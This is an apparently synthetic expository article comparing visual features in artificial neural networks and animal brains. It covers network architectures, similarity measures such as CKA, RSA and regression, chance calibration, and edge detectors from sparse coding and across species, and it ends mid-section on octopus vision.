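# Shared visual features in neural networks and brains, and how architecture changes them

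## Visual features, network designs and visual cortex

A visual feature is a property of an image that some part of a visual system responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle, a curve, a patch of fur or a face. Artificial neural networks that classify photographs develop detectors for many such features during training, and so do the brains of animals that see. The detectors are often alike, even though brains and networks have very little machinery in common. For example, oriented edge detectors appear in the first visual area of the cortex in cats, monkeys and mice, and also in the early layers of image classifiers, although nobody programmed them into the networks.

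Three questions about this agreement are easy to confuse: whether two systems really share a feature, why they share it, and whether the agreement holds for images other than ordinary photographs. Answering any of them requires some knowledge of both machine learning and neuroscience.

### Units, receptive fields and tuning curves

The smallest working part of an artificial network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. For example, a unit can act as a crude detector of vertical edges if its inputs are the brightness values of a 3 × 3 block of pixels and its weights are −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The sum is large when the block is dark on the left and bright on the right. If the block is uniform or the edge is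 turned by 90 degrees, the products cancel and the output is zero.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it, together with the pattern there that it responds to most strongly. For biological edge detectors, the standard model of that pattern is the Gabor filter, a set of stripes that fades out under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) envelope. In *Object recognition in primates*, Quaia and Krauzlis (2024) built a bank of these filters at four orientations and four sizes, with an envelope width of 40% of the stripe wavelength, as is typical of monkey and cat neurons. They modelled cells one stage earlier in the brain with a difference of Gaussians, which has an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, or the reverse. A single trained layer on top of the Gabor filters could separate faces from other images with better than 80% accuracy in realistic conditions, and the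 difference-of-Gaussians version did considerably worse. So edge detectors carry a fair amount of information about objects, even though they come much earlier in visual processing than face detectors.

A tuning curve plots how strongly a unit or neuron responds as one property of the image varies. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) uses the classic example of Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats, where the firing rate of many neurons in the first visual area follows a bell-shaped curve around a preferred edge angle. The response of one such neuron is ambiguous, because a neuron that prefers vertical fires equally for an edge tilted ten degrees left and one tilted ten degrees right. Only a group of neurons with different preferences can distinguish the two. A tuning curve also covers only the property the experimenter varied, so a unit with a clear curve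 for orientation may respond even more strongly to something that was not tested.

### Three operations and what each builds in

A network's architecture is its fixed layout of units and connections, as distinct from the weights it learns. Architecture matters here because it creates inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that exists before training. Most of the differences between modern vision networks come from three operations.

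Ordinary convolution is the oldest of them. Inside a network an image is a stack of maps, or channels (a colour photograph starts with three), and a convolutional layer slides small filters over the stack. In the notation of Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, slightly simplified, the output in channel $n$ at position $(x, y)$ is

$$G_{x,y,n} = \sum_{i,j,m} K_{i,j,m,n}\, F_{x+i,\,y+j,\,m}$$

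where $F$ is the input, $m$ runs over its channels, and $i$ and $j$ run over a small window, commonly 3 × 3. Two commitments sit in this formula. The sum covers only nearby positions, which is locality. And the filter $K$ carries no $x$ or $y$, so the same weights apply everywhere, which is weight sharing. As a result, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance). *Statistical Foundation Behind Machine Learning and Its Impact on Computer Vision* (2022) makes the practical point that the network does not have to learn this from data, and so needs no extra training pictures of the same object in different places. What remains to be learned is the content of the filters. Nothing in the formula asks for edges.

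Units in deeper layers depend on larger areas of the image. With 3 × 3 layers, a unit in the second layer depends on a 5 × 5 block of the image, and a unit in the third on a 7 × 7 block. But *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out that the block stays centred on the unit's own position.

Depthwise convolution drops the sum over channels:

$$G_{x,y,m} = \sum_{i,j} K_{i,j,m}\, F_{x+i,\,y+j,\,m}$$

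A depthwise separable convolution gives each channel its own spatial filter, then mixes the channels at each position with a 1 × 1 ("pointwise") convolution. Howard and colleagues used it to build a network for phones. For a layer with 3 × 3 filters and 512 channels in and out, it reduces the number of weights from 2.36 million to 0.27 million. Across their whole network, it reduced the number from 29.3 million to 4.2 million, while accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 71.7% to 70.6%.

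An ordinary convolutional layer has a separate spatial filter for every pairing of an input channel with an output channel. A depthwise separable layer is more restricted. The formulas in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) show that every output that draws on a given input channel gets the same filtered map, only scaled up or down. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) notes that the depthwise step, not the mixing step, does all of the spatial filtering. Researchers can therefore see which spatial patterns such a layer uses by looking at a short list of small filters.

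Self-attention starts from a different place. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, so that a picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 × 16, and turns each patch into a vector of numbers. From each vector, learned matrices compute a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output is

$$\mathrm{SA}(z) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right) v$$

where $z$ is the whole list of patch vectors and $D_h$ the length of a query. The product $qk^{\top}$ scores every patch against every other, the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and each patch receives the corresponding weighted average of the values. In a convolution the weights stay fixed once training ends. Here they depend on the picture. Kang (2026), in *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors*, gives the shortest statement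 of the contrast: convolution takes its neighbours by position in the image, self-attention by similarity of features. Kang also built a single operation that reproduces either one exactly, depending on its settings, so the two are less foreign to each other than they look.

Self-attention keeps a form of weight sharing, since the same matrices process every patch, but it has no locality. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their model adds a learned "position embedding" to each patch, and before training these embeddings hold no information about which patches are next to each other. After training, nearby patches had similar embeddings, and the embeddings reflected the image's rows and columns. The only locality left is the division of the image into patches. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* removes that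 too by treating every pixel as a patch, and the resulting model still worked for both recognising and generating images.

The benefit of built-in bias depends on the amount of training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet alone, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With training sets of 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers matched or exceeded the convolutional networks. These accuracy results don't show whether transformers that perform as well as convolutional networks have also learned the same features.

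There are two broad kinds of training. Supervised training gives each image a label and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the "loss", a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Self-supervised training takes its targets from the images themselves, for instance by training the network to predict hidden patches or to produce similar activity for two altered copies of the same image.

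### From the retina to IT

In monkeys, roughly half of the neocortex deals with vision. The ventral stream, the most important route for recognising objects, runs from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) of the thalamus to cortical areas V1, V2 and V4, and then to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) estimate that each cortical area adds a delay of about 10 milliseconds, and that image-specific activity is present across much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye.

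Neurons respond to increasingly complex patterns from V1 through V4 to IT. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* describes V1 neurons as responding to local oriented edges, some V4 neurons to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons to more complex shapes. Receptive fields also grow. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* lists 0.5–2 degrees of visual angle for V1 near the centre of gaze, 2–10 for V4 and 10–30 for IT; a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees. The IT figure is the least certain. DiCarlo and colleagues cite three studies with averages of 10, 16.5 and 24.5 degrees, and Quaia and Krauzlis argue that early estimates were too large because the experimenters used large pictures. Moving a small picture as little as 2 degrees from the centre of gaze sharply reduces the response.

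A deep convolutional network clearly follows a similar progression, from small fields and edges in early layers to large fields and shapes in later ones, but the parallel has limits. Most IT neurons are not detectors for particular objects. One neuron that DiCarlo and colleagues show responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object pictures, and those pictures had nothing obvious in common. Object identity becomes easy to read only from a weighted sum over a few hundred such neurons. The cortex also has connections from later areas back to earlier ones, which the three operations above lack. DiCarlo and colleagues treat rapid recognition as largely a one-way process, but only as a working hypothesis. Quaia and Krauzlis think the focus on IT is too narrow, because an animal has to notice an object at the edge of its vision before it can look straight at it.

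Mice, which supply much of the recent data, have a different visual system from primates. Their vision is very blurred by human standards, around 20/2000 on an eye chart, and they have no fovea, the small high-resolution centre of the primate retina. They have a V1 and, beyond it, a cluster of small areas that each cover only part of the visual field. Some anatomists argue that several of these are really one area, V2. No mouse area is an agreed counterpart of IT. Consistent with these differences, *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that a comparatively shallow network with low-resolution input was the best model of the mouse's visual cortex.

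Even where mice and monkeys share a feature, the neurons tuned to it are arranged differently. Orientation-tuned neurons are scattered through rodent V1 in a salt-and-pepper pattern, while in primates neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles and form orderly columns. The layout goes with ancestry rather than body size. According to Schmidt and Wolf, in *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits?*, the agouti, a very large rodent, lacks the columns, while the mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates, has them. The long primate hierarchy is not universal among mammals either. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* reports that, for the same 1,593 object pictures, the share of the neural response that the images could account for rose from V2 to the front of IT in macaques but peaked in V2 in tree shrews.

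### Convergence and contingency

Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved similar body shapes from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy, and few shapes allow this. Biologists call this convergence. Squid also hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks, because a shark's shape depends on a backbone, which squid lack. Contingency is this kind of dependence on something that could have been different.

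The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the terms convergence and contingency to learning systems, particularly to their abstractions, which are features that discard detail and keep what is useful. In vision, convergence means that separately built or trained systems arrive at similar features. Contingency means that a feature depends on some condition, such as the architecture, the training data or the training objective. A feature can be both convergent and contingent. For example, a hundred convolutional networks may all develop the same filter, but the filter may vanish once someone replaces the convolutions. We therefore learn little about what a feature depends on from finding it in many similar networks. Testing whether it depends on a particular condition requires changing that condition and checking whether the feature still appears.

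### Four levels of agreement

"These two systems share a feature" can mean at least four things.

The strictest is agreement between individual units: for a unit in one network there is a unit in the other with nearly the same tuning. A looser kind is agreement between directions in activity. The activity of a layer with 500 units is a point in a space with 500 axes, one per unit, and a feature can lie along a slanted direction that combines many of them. The difference is real because a network can often do without any particular choice of axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) shows this for a network of two linear layers. Rotate the activity of the first layer by a matrix $O$, let the second layer undo the rotation, and the output stays the same:

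$$W_2 O^{-1} O W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

Every unit in the middle may now have a different tuning curve, yet the network computes the same function as before. Nonlinear functions that act on each unit separately generally prevent this exact cancellation, so individual units may matter. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared networks with different architectures and training sets and found that their individual units aligned more closely than expected by chance, in deep layers as well as the first. This is evidence against the view that the axes are arbitrary, but units can align better than chance and still differ considerably.

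A third kind of agreement concerns which images a system represents as similar. Suppose one system has a unit for horizontal edges and a unit for vertical ones, so that a horizontal edge produces the activity (1, 0) and a vertical edge (0, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the edges produce (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The first unit no longer distinguishes them, but the distance between the two points is still 1.41. Kriegeskorte and Wei call the full set of such distances the representational geometry. Their central point is that the units' tuning determines the geometry, but different tunings can produce the same geometry. This makes geometry convenient for comparing a brain with a network, where nobody knows which neuron should correspond to which unit. It also means that two systems can have identical geometry even when none of their units match.

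Behaviour is the loosest level of similarity, requiring only that two systems give the same answers. A person and a network can agree on the label for every photograph in a test set while relying on different features, and only pictures from outside that set would reveal the difference.

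## How researchers compare features across networks and brains

To compare features across two systems, researchers show both the same images and record the responses in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image and one column per unit or neuron. The rows correspond because the images are the same, but the columns don't. Unit 12 of one network has no special relation to unit 12 of another, since shuffling a layer's units, along with their outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. The main methods differ in how freely a researcher may line up the columns. More freedom makes a high score easier to get but less informative about individual features.

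### Preferred images and tuning curves

The most direct method is to look at the images that produce a unit's strongest responses. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) displayed the nine image patches with the highest activation for a unit, so a reader can see whether two units in different networks both respond to, say, a diagonal edge. But a first-layer unit in their networks operated at 55 × 55 positions in each of 50,000 test images, or about 150 million patches, so two units could share their top nine and differ over most of the rest. Some units also respond to unrelated things, such as the detectors Li and colleagues mention that fire for both wheels and faces. If the top nine patches all show wheels, a reader can't tell that the unit also responds to faces.

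Tuning curves include weak responses as well as strong ones, and experimenters can measure them the same way in a neuron and a unit, using the same stripes at the same angles. But two cells with identical orientation curves may still respond quite differently to a photograph. With both methods, someone also has to choose which units to show, and a figure with ten convincing pairs may leave out hundreds of units that match nothing. Inspection can therefore show that a feature exists in both systems, but not how much of either system consists of shared features.

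### One-to-one matching

To match units, researchers score every pair, usually by the correlation of their responses over many images. Suppose one network has features A1 to A3, another has B1 to B3, and the correlations are as follows.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Matching each A feature to its best B feature pairs A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for a mean of (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.80. If each B feature can be used only once, the best assignment is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a mean of (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.63. The looser rule overstates convergence because it counts B1 twice and leaves out B2, which has no good counterpart. Its result also depends on the direction of matching, since matching each B feature to its best A feature gives a mean of 0.63.

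The strict rule, by contrast, can understate how similar two networks are. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters to cover the variation among faces while another uses five. The sixth filter then ends up with an almost unrelated partner, even though both networks cover the same variation. A1 and A2 might be such a case. A low score under the strict rule can therefore mean that a feature is missing, or only that the two networks divide the same information differently. A high score applies only to the images tested, so two units that agree on photographs may disagree on drawings.

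*Convergent Learning* was an early test of how closely networks match when they differ only in their random starting weights. Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, all closely modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Their accuracies were nearly identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The team then correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another.

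For most first-layer units, the two rules gave the same match. The best pairs were almost perfect copies, while the worst had correlations of about 0.3. The share of units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. This threshold is lenient, since two units with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations, gave much the same results as correlation.

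These mismatches arose even though the architecture and data were the same. To show that a new architecture removes a feature, researchers therefore first have to show that the feature appears reliably when the old architecture is trained from different random starts. Most individual units in the fourth layer of these networks would not meet that standard.

Li and colleagues also tried a looser comparison, predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. This fits the idea that small groups of units represent the same information in different ways. From the third layer on, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the team could not tell whether the features differed or the fitting had failed.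 *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) develops the group idea into a theory, in which two groups of units match if their activity spans the same subspace, whether or not their individual units match.

### Similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without matching their individual units. For each system, a researcher measures how much the responses to each pair of images differ and collects the results in a dissimilarity matrix. With 100 images, that makes 4,950 values per system. The RSA score is the correlation between the two systems' dissimilarities, commonly a rank correlation. Because the rows and columns of each matrix both represent images, RSA can compare a system of 4,096 units with one of 200 recorded neurons.

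The method does not compare the tuning of individual units, which can change without affecting the distances between images, as in the earlier example of rotated axes. With rank correlation, it compares only the order of the dissimilarities, not how much they differ. If three pairs of images have dissimilarities of 2, 3 and 4 in one system and 2, 5 and 6 in the other, the score is 1 because the order is the same.

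Centred kernel alignment (CKA) keeps the sizes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) brought it into the comparison of neural networks, with the same basic idea of measuring the similarity between images inside each system first and comparing the results afterwards. In its linear form, after subtracting the mean from each column of $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

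Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances (up to a constant) between every unit in one system and every unit in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two image-by-image similarity matrices. Rotating the axes or multiplying all the activity by one constant leaves CKA unchanged, but rescaling a single feature changes it.

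That last property can make CKA misleading about shared features. Suppose two systems each have two uncorrelated features. They share the first, but their second features are unrelated. If the shared feature varies three times as strongly as the others, CKA is 81/82, or 0.99, although half of each system's features have no counterpart in the other. One-to-one matching would give 0.5. CKA can also understate similarity. If two systems have the same two features at equal strength, multiplying one feature in the second system by three lowers CKA from 1 to 0.78. Adding eight extra copies of that feature instead has the same effect. A high CKA therefore shows that the strongest sources of variation agree, but not whether weaker features do.

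According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), centered kernel alignment (CKA) could detect the similarity between corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, while several other common measures could not.

### Predicting neurons by linear regression

Most comparisons between networks and single neurons use a linear encoding model. It predicts the response of a neuron to image $i$ as a weighted sum of the network's features,

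$$\hat{y}_i = b + \sum_j w_j x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the response of unit $j$. Researchers fit the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ on some of the images and measure the correlation between predicted and actual responses on the others. The split is essential. A layer often has more units than the experiment has images, and with that many adjustable weights the model can reproduce almost any set of training responses, including noise.

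Of the methods here, regression allows the most freedom in aligning the columns, because a neuron may correspond to any weighted combination of hundreds of units. A good prediction shows that the layer contains the information needed to approximate the neuron's responses, in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that any single unit resembles the neuron. For example, one trained layer on top of Quaia and Krauzlis's Gabor filters could separate faces from other images, although no Gabor filter is a face detector.

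A flexible mapping from model to brain makes it hard to tell models apart. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) reviews results in which models with very different architectures and training match neural data about equally well, especially when the mapping is flexible. The networks may really share the brain's features, but it could equally be that the regression used for the mapping has compensated for their differences.

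Regression also tests prediction in only one direction. A network can predict every recorded neuron and still contain a great deal of information that the neurons lack, which a symmetric score such as CKA cannot reveal. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) measured each direction separately, using information imbalance. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour in system A and checked how near that neighbour was in system B. A value of 0 means that A's nearest neighbours are also nearest in B, and 1 means that they are no nearer than random images. The imbalance was 0.4 or lower from a late layer of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, to the layers of a transformer trained to classify, and about 0.6 in the other direction. So DINOv2's late layer seems to hold information that the classifier lacks.

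### Chance agreement in wide and deep networks

A similarity score means little unless one knows what unrelated systems would score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways that bigger networks get higher scores without being more similar.

Wider layers raise the CKA score that two unrelated systems get by chance. The correlations between two sets of random numbers are never exactly zero, and CKA adds up their squares over all pairs of units, so the chance level grows roughly with $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of units per layer and $n$ is the number of images. In simulations with pure noise, raw CKA approached 0.8 at the largest widths, while RSA stayed near zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the images of one system are shuffled, the average score is exactly $\sqrt{P_X P_Y}/(n-1)$,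 where $P_X$ and $P_Y$ are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the two layers spread their activity. For 1,024 images, the chance level is about 0.10 if both systems have an effective dimension of 100, and 0.49 if both have 500.

Network depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they often compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. With more pairs, the highest score is higher on average, even if all the similarity is due to chance.

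The remedy of Gröger and colleagues is to shuffle the images of one system, so that each row of $X$ meets the wrong row of $Y$, and to recompute the score. They repeat this at least 200 times. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to all layers and take the maximum again each time. The threshold $\tau$ is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and the calibrated score is

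$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect 1 stays at 1.

They applied this calibration to the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the theory that capable networks converge on a common representation of the world. The data were 1,024 images with captions. 17 vision models processed the images and 12 language models processed the captions, giving 204 pairs of models. Besides CKA, they measured mutual nearest neighbours, which is the share of an image's ten closest neighbours in one system that are also among its ten closest in the other. The share expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width of the networks. Before calibration, both measures rose with the capability of the language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between capability and linear CKA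 from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for a version of CKA with its own bias correction from 0.65 to −0.01. The correlation for nearest neighbours barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so the calibration removed much of the growth in global similarity but not the similarity itself. The remaining growth is in how closely the pairs match on which images are neighbours. When Gröger and colleagues used a form of CKA sensitive to exact distances between close neighbours, the similarity of many pairs was indistinguishable from chance.

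Researchers have objected to both halves of this result. Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself can erase a real trend. When similarity is measured as the maximum over pairs of layers, the threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest actual score. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. The test included only three sizes of LLaMA-1, so its numbers are weak evidence about trends, but they show how much the procedure matters. The choice of normalisation also mattered in one family, where a different way of normalising the activity reversed the trends of both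 CKA and nearest neighbours. Whether global similarity grows with scale is an open question.

The nearest-neighbour result depends on the number of images. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, agreement between an image model and a language model on the ten nearest fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. In a large one, the image model finds cars in the same pose and the language model finds captions about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours in a larger pool lie closer to the image, so the test measures finer similarities. They add that agreement stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the pool.

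Shi and colleagues found that each doubling of the image set lowered agreement between vision models by about 14%, compared with about a third between vision and language models. The comparison between vision models is more relevant to visual features, but the score still measures neighbourhoods of images and does not identify which units produce them.

### Noise ceilings and untrained networks

Unlike an artificial unit, a neuron responds differently when the same picture is shown again, so even a perfect model cannot predict a single response exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score a perfect model could reach. If the responses to two presentations of the same images have a correlation of $\rho$, and the noise is independent each time, the ceiling for predicting one presentation is $\sqrt{\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.49$, the ceiling is 0.7, and a model with a correlation of 0.56 has reached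 80% of it. Averaging over repeated presentations raises the ceiling. For very noisy neurons, the ceiling is close to zero, and dividing a model's score by it magnifies chance errors. Many studies therefore exclude these neurons, so their results apply only to the reliable ones.

When comparing a model with several people, researchers can estimate the ceiling from how well those people agree, for instance by measuring how closely one person's dissimilarity matrix matches the average of everyone else's. A model that scores below the ceiling misses something that people share. Bosch and colleagues report that models in recent work rarely reach it.

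Whether a model reaches the ceiling doesn't settle whether its design is right. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) tested the comparison methods on artificial networks, whose architecture is known. AlexNet predicted brain recordings as well as, or slightly better than, it predicted another AlexNet. If a model predicts a network with its own architecture no better than it predicts the brain, the score can do little to distinguish the correct architecture from a wrong one.

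Untrained networks are the other necessary control. They have the full architecture but random weights, so any similarity to a brain cannot come from the network's training. Shuffling the images only tests whether two systems are related at all. Random weights still preserve some relations between photographs, since two nearly identical pictures produce nearly identical activity in almost any network and in the visual cortex. The regression also fits its own weights to the random features. Suppose a trained network predicts a set of neurons with a correlation of 0.50, and the same network before training reaches 0.35. Only the difference of 0.15 is evidence that training made the network more like the brain, because the 0.35 reflects the architecture, the choice of images and the fitting.

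Researchers need to run this control separately for each layer, because some layers become more similar to the brain than others. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) followed vision models through training and found that all layers became more similar to the brain, and deeper layers ended with higher similarity scores than earlier ones.

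## Edge and motion detectors that arose independently

Edge detectors are the best-documented feature that brains and networks share. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel won a Nobel Prize for experiments that revealed them in V1, as The Transmitter recounts in *Cephalopods, vision's next frontier*. They worked mainly with cats and monkeys and sorted the neurons into simple and complex cells.

A simple cell's receptive field consists of parallel strips, some where light excites the cell and others where darkness does. The cell responds to an edge only at a particular angle and position. A complex cell also responds best to one angle, but the edge can be anywhere in its receptive field, and either side can be the bright one.

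The standard model of a simple cell has the same form as an artificial unit, as Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings*, with a Gabor filter as its weights. The filter is

$$g(u,v)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+\gamma^2v^2}{2s^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\ell}+\psi\right)$$

where $u$ is the distance across the stripes and $v$ the distance along them. The envelope has size $s$ and elongation $\gamma$, and the stripes have wavelength $\ell$. The phase $\psi$ slides the stripes under the envelope. At $\psi=0$ the filter prefers a bright bar with dark sides, and at $\psi=90°$ it prefers an edge.

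A simple model of a complex cell needs only two such filters, with their stripes offset by a quarter of a cycle. If the image is a striped pattern whose position is given by a phase $\theta$, the filters output $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Each output changes as the pattern moves, but the sum of their squares is always 1. A unit that computes this sum therefore responds to stripes of a particular orientation regardless of their position.

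Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell prefers a particular angle because it receives input from several LGN neurons whose receptive fields lie in a row. The Transmitter's *Calcium imaging* reports that recent imaging of synapses in mice also places the origin of orientation tuning in the visual cortex. But some of the input to the cortex is already orientation selective, at least in rodents. *Altered proportions of retinal cell types and distinct visual codes in rodents* classed 10% of light-responsive LGN neurons as orientation selective in house mice, and 11% in *Rhabdomys*, the African striped mouse.

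### Edge filters from sparse coding

The wiring explains how a cell can prefer an angle, but not why such cells would be useful. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested the idea that they provide an economical description of natural scenes. They treated an image patch $I$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$, and looked for the patterns that minimise

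$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is larger when activity is spread over many coefficients. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight, and $\sigma$ sets the scale of the coefficients. Olshausen and Field tried $S(x)=|x|$, among other penalties. With $\sigma=1$, this penalty is 1 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71), although both pairs have the same sum of squares. They also tried $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$, with similar results.

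Training alternates between two steps, neither of which specifies edges or orientations. The algorithm first holds the patterns fixed and finds the coefficients for each patch that minimize the objective function. It then adjusts each pattern towards the difference between the patch and its reconstruction, in proportion to the pattern's coefficient.

The reconstruction term alone doesn't produce edge detectors. Principal components analysis minimises squared error with a limited number of patterns, and on natural images it gives striped patterns that extend across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field found that these components looked the same after they scrambled the images so that each spatial frequency kept its strength but not its alignment with the others. This scrambling destroys the edges but preserves the correlations between pairs of pixels, and principal components depend only on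 those correlations.

An edge is a place where many spatial frequencies line up. Reproducing it with patch-wide stripes requires combining many stripes that add up at the edge and cancel elsewhere. Using single pixels also requires many coefficients, since a long edge covers many pixels. A short, elongated pattern that lies along the edge needs only a few active coefficients. The penalty therefore favours local, oriented patterns. Because natural scenes contain both fine and coarse structure, the set comes to include patterns of several sizes.

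Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest, which they had filtered to stop coarse variations in brightness from dominating the error. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns were localised, oriented and selective for scale. They matched simple cells in V1 well but not exactly. Their average length was 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and they responded to a range of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide, compared with about 1.5 (an octave is a doubling of frequency).

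In a control test on artificial images, the algorithm learned single pixels from images made of a few scattered pixels, and gratings from images made of a few gratings. So the edge filters depend on the statistics of natural scenes, not just on the algorithm. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that their model left out direction selectivity and the nonlinear responses of later neurons.

Pandey and colleagues argue that fitting a clean Gabor filter to each V1 neuron hides real variability, and instead treat receptive fields as random draws from a distribution with the right overall structure. This model fits V1 data from mice and monkeys. They then built networks whose first-layer weights were drawn from such a distribution and kept fixed. On artificial learning tasks, these networks needed fewer units and fewer training examples than networks with unstructured random weights. Roughly suitable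 filters may therefore be useful even if they aren't individually tuned.

### The first layer of trained networks

AlexNet is the classic example of an image classifier that learns edge filters. During training, many of its 96 first-layer filters develop into Gabor-like stripes, and others become blobs of colour. Li and colleagues showed that most of these filters recur when training starts from different random weights. AlexNet's training objective rewards correct labels and includes no explicit penalty on the number of active units, so sparse coding is sufficient to produce edge filters but not necessary.

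Edge detectors can also arise without convolution. Olshausen and Field's patterns shared no weights across positions, so the algorithm had to learn an edge at the top of a patch separately from the same edge at the bottom. A vision transformer's patch filters also share no weights across positions within a patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues displayed the leading principal components of these filters, and many resemble stripes or gratings. This is weaker evidence than AlexNet's individual filters, because a principal component blends many filters and can look oriented even when the underlying data contain no edges, as the scrambled photographs show.

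### Orientation in owls, octopuses and flies

Cats and monkeys may have inherited their edge detectors from a common mammalian ancestor. Owls are more distantly related to both. In 1976, Pettigrew and Konishi reported orientation-selective neurons in the barn owl's visual Wulst, a region at the top of the forebrain that lacks the six layers of mammalian cortex. These neurons resembled those in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. But the last common ancestor of owls and mammals, which lived more than 300 million years ago, already had eyes and a forebrain, and many anatomists trace the Wulst and the mammalian cortex to the same part of the embryonic brain. Owls may therefore have evolved orientation tuning independently, using parts inherited from that ancestor.

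Octopuses would provide a much stronger test. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had no vision, so any similarity in visual processing is probably convergent. For decades, researchers could not record from the octopus's optic lobe because its neurons are tiny and densely packed. Cristopher Niell's team at the University of Oregon solved this by injecting a dye that glows when neurons are active. They then showed films of flashing squares, moving dots and sweeping bars to an isolated eye and brain.

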